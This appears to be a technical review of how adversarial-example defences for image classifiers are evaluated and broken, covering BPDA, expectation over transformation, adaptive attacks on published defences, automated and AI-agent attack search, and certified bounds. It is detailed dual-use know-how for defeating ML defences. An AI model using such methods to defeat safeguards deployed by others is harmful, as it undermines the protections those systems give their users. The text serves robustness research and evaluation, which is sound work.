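Some repairs were much simpler. Running PGD for 100 steps instead of 10 reduced the accuracy of an ensemble trained for diverse predictions from 48% to zero. Across seven defences, accuracy was between 32% and 95% in the original evaluations and between 0% and 9% in the repaired ones. Every run that left accuracy far above the repaired figure triggered at least one indicator. This is encouraging, but Pintor and colleagues chose most of these defences because they already knew the evaluations were wrong, and they tested on only 100 images.

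False alarms are harder to judge. No indicator triggered on an undefended or an adversarially trained network. But the check with an unlimited budget triggered for all six of the more recent defences they tested, usually on 2 to 5 of 10 images, and they call all six evaluations unreliable. One of those defences, by Carmon and colleagues, also appears in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, where PGD with an unlimited budget reduced its accuracy to 0%, so the alarm for that defence may have come from how they ran the unlimited attack.

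The indicators can also miss a problem. The unstable predictions indicator, for example, uses points within an $\ell_2$ distance of only 0.001. The earlier bumpy loss, $x + 0.02\sin(100x)$, often misleads gradient attacks, but near $x = 0.5$ a move of 0.001 changes it by at most 0.003. That is about 0.6%, below the 10% threshold. Imbalanced gradients would probably also go undetected, because PGD can converge smoothly to the wrong place and still succeed when the budget is unlimited. Pintor and colleagues say that a stronger attack may still lower accuracy when no indicator triggers, just as software that passes its tests may still contain bugs.

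### Testing an attack where the answer is known

An evaluator can also test the attack on a classifier with a known weakness. Carlini and colleagues recommend this for any new attack, using either defences that others have broken or models built to be insecure. The one-pixel classifier that rounds its input would be suitable. Moving the pixel from 0.52 to 0.49 changes the label, so an attack with a budget of 0.03 has failed if the classifier still labels this image correctly.

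If a defence contains a component without a useful derivative, one suggested test is to add that component to an undefended network and attack the combination. Thermometer encoding shows why this helps. A network with the encoding but no adversarial training kept 50% accuracy under an attack by the encoding's designers at a perturbation budget of 0.031. Undefended CIFAR-10 networks normally fall to almost zero under PGD at that budget, so either the encoding was remarkably effective or the attack was weak. Athalye and colleagues' attack reduced accuracy to 0%, which showed that the designers' attack was weak.

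Planting adversarial examples would remove this ambiguity. The evaluator picks a point within the perturbation budget of each image and alters the classifier to misclassify that point. Robust accuracy is then zero by construction, so any accuracy left after the attack is due to the attack failing. It is hard to make the planted examples about as difficult to find as real ones. If the classifier is wrong only at a single isolated point, no practical attack will find it, and if it is wrong over half the allowed region, even random noise will. An attack that finds the planted examples could still fail on the original defence, whose own adversarial examples may be harder to find.

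## How is an adaptive attack built, and what does it prove?

The attack that reduced thermometer encoding to 0% accuracy worked because Athalye and colleagues designed it around the encoding. They define an adaptive attack as one that an attacker builds after the defence has been fully specified, using everything known about the defence and limited only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker has to adapt the attack to the new version.

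Much of the work lies in finding out why the gradient is useless. Athalye and colleagues describe three types of obfuscated gradient:

| Type | Typical cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered | Rounding or numerical error makes the gradient missing or wrong | Use a smooth stand-in on the backward pass |
| Stochastic | The defence makes random choices at test time | Average the gradient over those choices |
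| Vanishing or exploding | The defence runs a long loop on each input | Change variables so that the gradient bypasses the loop |

### A stand-in for rounding

Suppose a defence first rounds the pixel values with a function $g$ and then applies a classifier $f$. Backpropagation multiplies the derivative of $f$ by the derivative of $g$, which is zero almost everywhere. BPDA, the technique that the Sabre evaluation misapplied, uses the real $g$ on the forward pass but the derivative of a similar, smooth function on the backward pass. Rounding changes the image only slightly, so $g(x) \approx x$ and the simplest stand-in is the identity function, whose derivative is 1. The gradient at an image $\hat x$ is then

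$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x} \approx \nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u=g(\hat x)}$$

In other words, the attacker rounds the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the rounded image, and applies that gradient to the original.

For example, a defence might round the two pixels of an image, $(0.58, 0.44)$, to the nearest tenth, giving $(0.6, 0.4)$. The classifier multiplies the rounded values and labels the image "bright" if the product exceeds 0.21. Here the product is 0.24, so the label is "bright". Rounding makes the true gradient zero, so FGSM and PGD both stall. If the attacker replaces rounding with the identity when computing the gradient, the gradient of the product is $(0.4, 0.6)$, so the attacker should lower both pixels. One FGSM step with a budget of 0.05 gives $(0.53, 0.39)$, which the defence rounds to $(0.5, 0.4)$. The product is now 0.20, and the label flips. The change to the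 second pixel had no effect, because 0.39 still rounds to 0.4. Gradients from a stand-in like the identity are only approximate, so an attack may need more steps than usual.

Some components change the input too much for the identity function to work. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel into a row of entries, each of which jumps from 0 to 1 at its own threshold. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a ramp that rises steadily above the threshold.

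If no suitable formula is available, the attacker can train a network as a stand-in. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, Khan and Krawczyk (2025) attack a detector that scores each part of an image by its distance to the nearest stored example. The nearest example can switch abruptly as the image changes, which makes the gradient very noisy. They train a small network to predict the distance and run PGD through that network.

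The real component should normally stay on the forward pass, because an attack that uses the stand-in on both passes optimises an image for a classifier that differs from the real one. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in on both passes was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and completely ineffective against PixelDefend.

### Averaging over random choices

If a defence transforms each image with a random function $t$, a single gradient describes only one draw. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over several draws, just as an attacker can average it over noisy copies of an image:

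$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_j(x))$$

Suppose raising a pixel's value increases the loss at a rate of 3 under half of the transformations and decreases it at a rate of 1 under the other half. A single randomly drawn transformation gives the wrong direction half the time, but the average rate is an increase of 1, so the attacker should raise the pixel's value.

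An attacker can break a defence that uses random transformations without trying every one. One ImageNet defence rescales each image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels across, then pads it at a random position to 331, which allows 12,528 combinations. The designers' best attack used a small fixed set of combinations and left 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed a larger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues sampled the combinations instead of trying them all, and reduced accuracy to 0%.

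Athalye and colleagues needed only ten gradients per step to attack stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of a network. Its designers had tested it only with single-step gradient attacks. Athalye and colleagues also had to fix a second problem, a numerical fault that made the gradients explode. To guard against chance successes, they repeated the test and counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. Accuracy was still below 10% at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

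### Avoiding a long loop

Backpropagation through a loop multiplies the derivatives of all its steps. Over 100 steps, halving the gradient at each step shrinks it by a factor of about $10^{30}$, and doubling it at each step enlarges it by the same factor.

The remedy is to search over a new variable $z$ and set $x = h(z)$, with a differentiable function $h$ chosen so that

$$g(h(z)) = h(z) \quad \text{for every } z$$

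The defence's loop, $g$, leaves any image of the form $h(z)$ unchanged, so the attacker can differentiate $f(h(z))$ and ignore the loop.

The attack on Defense-GAN is an example of how an adaptive attack is built and where it can fail. Defense-GAN uses a generator $G$, a network that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image of a digit. For each input, the defence searches for the $z$ that gives the closest image, then classifies $G(z)$ instead of the input. Athalye and colleagues searched over $z$ directly and found generator outputs that are close to the original image but that the classifier gets wrong. If the defence's search were perfect, it would return these images unchanged and the defence would fail every time. In practice the search is imperfect and alters them, so the classifier often gets them right. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA instead, which succeeded on 45% of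 images.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues applied these techniques to defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference. They tested all nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly.

| Defence | Gradient problem | Dataset | Accuracy under the new attack |
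|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST | 55% |
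| PGD training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The $\ell_\infty$ budget was 0.031 for most rows and 0.015 for cascade training. The input transformations and Defense-GAN have $\ell_2$ budgets, so their figures aren't comparable with the others. Where designers also combined their defence with adversarial training, the table gives the accuracy without it.

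The 9% for PixelDefend is close to the 10% that Uesato and colleagues reached with SPSA, which is good evidence that the original figure of 46% was wrong. But both attacks took more than a small adjustment to PGD, and PixelDefend's designers had dismissed a direct attack as too difficult because of the vanishing gradients and the computation required.

PGD training lost almost nothing. Cascade training also kept the accuracy its designers had reported, which was low because they had tested it properly.

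### When PGD and Carlini-Wagner both fail

An adaptive attack sometimes needs a new objective even when the gradients are fine. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "The Odds are Odd", a detector that adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the logits shift too far towards another class. Its reported detection rate was 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and both PGD and Carlini-Wagner examples were easy to detect.

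The two attacks fail for opposite reasons. PGD keeps raising the loss, so the classifier ends up unusually confident in the wrong label. The Carlini-Wagner attack stops just past the decision boundary, where a little noise changes the label back. The detector reacts to both. Tramèr and colleagues instead took an ordinary image $x_t$ of another class and used PGD to copy its logits:

$$\min_{x'}\ \lVert z(x') - z(x_t)\rVert_2^2$$

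The attacked image then appears ordinary in any test based on the logits. This attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17% of the images. Averaging the same objective over the noise reduced detection to 0%. The detector's own evaluation had also averaged over noise, but it used PGD's usual objective, which still produced abnormally confident predictions.

A classifier based on generative models had also resisted PGD and Carlini-Wagner. It scores each class by combining four quantities, only one of which differed much between classes. Running PGD on that quantity alone, averaged over more random samples, reduced accuracy to below 5% on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues also noticed that the MNIST version misclassified the same clean image 5% to 10% of the time because of its randomness, so an attacker could succeed by repeatedly submitting an unaltered image.

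### Thirteen defences already tested with adaptive attacks

Tramèr and colleagues examined these two defences and eleven others from leading conferences, and substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen. By then nearly every new defence came with some kind of adaptive evaluation, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. But designers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

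The successful attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced. Tramèr and colleagues read each defence's paper and code, guessed which part was stopping the attack, and tried plain gradient descent on a suitable loss before anything more elaborate. They insist on a consistent loss, meaning that a higher loss always gives a stronger attack. Without one, even a perfect optimiser can return an image that fails to fool the defence.

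k-Winners-Take-All is the defence by Xiao and colleagues that keeps only the strongest activations in each layer. Suppose a layer produces the values 2.00, 1.99 and 0.50 and keeps only the largest. It passes on $(2.00, 0, 0)$. If a tiny change to the image raises the second value to 2.01, the layer passes on $(0, 2.01, 0)$ and everything after it receives a different input. The gradient describes how the loss changes while the same values win, and contains no information about the switch. Xiao and colleagues designed this deliberately to defeat gradient attacks.

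They reported CIFAR-10 accuracies of 13.1% without adversarial training and 50.0% with it, at 8/255. Their evaluation had several gaps:

- Its gradient attacks took only 20 to 40 steps, with no restarts.
- Its only black-box test transferred examples from a separately trained copy, and two such networks can differ a lot internally.
- Some of its attacks minimised the $\ell_2$ length of the change, although the claim concerned $\ell_\infty$.
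- It had no plot of accuracy against budget, which could have revealed the masking.

Tramèr and colleagues first increased PGD to 400 steps, but the loss jumped about and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by accident. They then plotted the loss near clean images and saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. So they estimated the average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 random perturbations of the image at each of 100 steps. Accuracy fell to 0% without adversarial training and 0.16% with it. AutoAttack, which nobody had adapted to the defence, left 18.5% accuracy on an adversarially trained network of the same kind. The adapted attack takes about two million evaluations per image, but adversarial examples still exist when a defence only makes them slower to find.

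The 0.16% also means that the defence had ruined adversarial training, which works far better on its own. During training, the attack couldn't find strong examples, so the network never learned to resist them. Thermometer encoding had weakened adversarial training in the same way.

The other defence has a more ordinary fault. It uses error-correcting codes, which make a message recoverable even when a few bits are wrong. Each class gets a code word, such as 0011 for "cat" and 0101 for "dog", and a separate network predicts each bit. If the networks return 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8, the closest code word is 0011, so the answer is "cat". An attacker should have to change the outputs of several networks at once to change the answer.

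The defence's designers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at 0.5. They took the drop in accuracy as evidence against gradient masking, but overlooked that a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image plain grey, which should have reduced accuracy to the 10% expected from guessing.

Tramèr and colleagues found the probable cause in the code. Each network's score went through a sigmoid, which squeezes it between 0 and 1, and then through a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm. A score of 20 becomes $1 - 2 \times 10^{-9}$ after the sigmoid, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to exactly 1, where the computed derivative is zero. When they removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and used the Carlini-Wagner loss, accuracy fell below 20%. It fell below 5% when they also targeted each of the nine wrong classes, with five random starts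 per class, and kept any successful adversarial example found along the way.

### Compression as a defence

Attackers have to check whether a stand-in for the true gradient works better than the true gradient itself. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classification, in the hope of removing the adversarial change. The trained stand-in is a network that imitates the compressor. The attacks ran ten steps of PGD at 4/255 against ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier.

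| Compression model | Clean | PGD, true gradients | PGD, identity stand-in | PGD, trained stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 78.8% | 10.9% | 1.0% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 11.8% | 44.7% | 24.0% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 16.3% | 39.4% | 29.0% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 35.9% | 56.4% | 47.6% |

Hyperprior looks almost invulnerable when the attack uses its true gradients, but replacing them with a stand-in removes nearly all of that robustness. Räber and colleagues confirmed that this was gradient masking by replacing the gradient through Hyperprior with random numbers, which made almost no difference to the accuracy.

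CRDR can reconstruct images with more or less realism, and the more realistic version fills in plausible detail such as the texture of leaves. Attacks on both versions work better with true gradients than with either substitute, and the more realistic version keeps more accuracy. Räber and colleagues conclude that its robustness comes from realism, not from gradient masking.

The comparison with stand-ins supports them, but 35.9% is too high. On 5,000 images, accuracy for the realistic version fell from 36.1% with ten attack steps to 20.8% with 100 and 19.2% with 400. The less realistic version fell from 16.2% to 7.7%, so the realistic version is still more accurate, though both accuracies are lower. Both versions also show signs of some masking. Their loss surfaces varied about six times as much as that of the classifier alone, and at 16/255 the trained stand-in sometimes produced a stronger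 attack than the true gradient. Räber and colleagues argue that CRDR's failure at large budgets makes its robustness at small ones more credible, but networks with clearly masked gradients have also passed that check.

CRDR also did not improve classifiers that were already robust. When Räber and colleagues put it in front of 11 leading RobustBench models, every model's accuracy fell.

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, can also clean an image before classification. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that the robustness of such defences collapsed when later researchers computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough of the randomness. Taking a majority vote over several cleaned copies didn't prevent this.

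### Can software build the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. A year later, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, argued that such attacks consist of reusable parts that a program can search through and combine. In tests on 24 defences, their search found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on ten models, and did about as well or slightly better on the rest. This weakens Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion, although a search can use only the parts people give it.

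AI agents that write code aren't restricted in that way. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, collected 51 implementations of defences from real research code and 24 tidy versions written as exercises. They count a defence as broken if the agent's attack reduces accuracy to less than half of its clean value. Their agent has to run the defence, make it differentiable, attack it with FGSM to check that the gradient is useful, and then extend the attack to PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code in the first version of the study, progressed as follows:

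| Stage | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Running the defence | 31 |
| Making it differentiable | 22 |
| FGSM | 13 |
| PGD | 11 |

The agent failed at the second stage on about a third of the defences that ran, usually because it couldn't replace a component that had no derivative. In one case it wrote its own gradient, which returned the sum of the pixel values. When a gradient existed but pointed the wrong way, the agent never found the right fix. Old software was also an obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library.

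The later, published version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports higher scores. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the exercises, and the strongest combination of agents broke 37% and 87%. These results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they probably understate what current agents can do. *Claudini* (2026) reports that an AI agent has since devised state-of-the-art attack algorithms, though these target language models rather than image classifiers.

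When an agent breaks a defence, the result is as convincing as if a person had done it, because anyone can check the images. But if it fails, that is poor evidence for the defence, since the cause may be an outdated library.

### What success and failure prove

If a defender claims 57% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.031 and an attack within the threat model reduces it to 5%, the claim is wrong, no matter how the attacker found the images. The images must fool the defender's own model or a faithful copy, because images that fool a simplified version may not fool the original.

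A successful adaptive attack shows that a defence's reported robustness was too high. It doesn't prove that the underlying idea is worthless, and Tramèr and colleagues say that some versions of the techniques they broke may still improve robustness. It also doesn't always show that gradient masking was the cause. If replacing only the derivative of one component makes PGD succeed, the original gradient was the problem. With "The Odds are Odd", the attackers instead had to change the objective, because standard attacks were optimising for the wrong kind of image.

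A failed attack lowers confidence that a weakness exists, by an amount that depends on how good the attack was. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that a new defence has a serious weakness, and that a careful adaptive attack would find such a weakness 70% of the time. If the attack fails, the chance of a weakness becomes

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2} \approx 55\%$$

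If a defence has an 80% chance of being flawed before testing, and an attack would find the flaw only 10% of the time, a failed attack lowers that chance only to 78%. The 80% is an assumption, but the records from 2018 and 2020 suggest that the starting figure should be high.

### Certified bounds

A certificate is a proof that no allowed change to a particular image can alter its label. Suppose the true class's logit is 4 higher than any other, and we can prove that a change of $\ell_2$ length $r$ reduces this lead by at most $10r$. Then no change shorter than 0.4 can alter the label. The image is therefore certified for a budget of 0.3 but not for 0.5, although it may still be robust at 0.5.

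If $C(i)$ is the share of test images that model $i$ classifies correctly with a certificate for the whole budget, then

$$C(i) \le A(i) \le R(i,j)$$

where $A(i)$ is the true robust accuracy and $R(i,j)$ the accuracy under attack $j$. Suppose the certified accuracy is 40% and PGD leaves 50%. The true figure is between them, so PGD can be overstating robustness by at most 10 points, whatever the state of the gradients. No number of failed attacks can supply such a limit.

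The proof covers only the stated norm and budget, and it depends on the software that checks it. Talluri reports that researchers have found bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.
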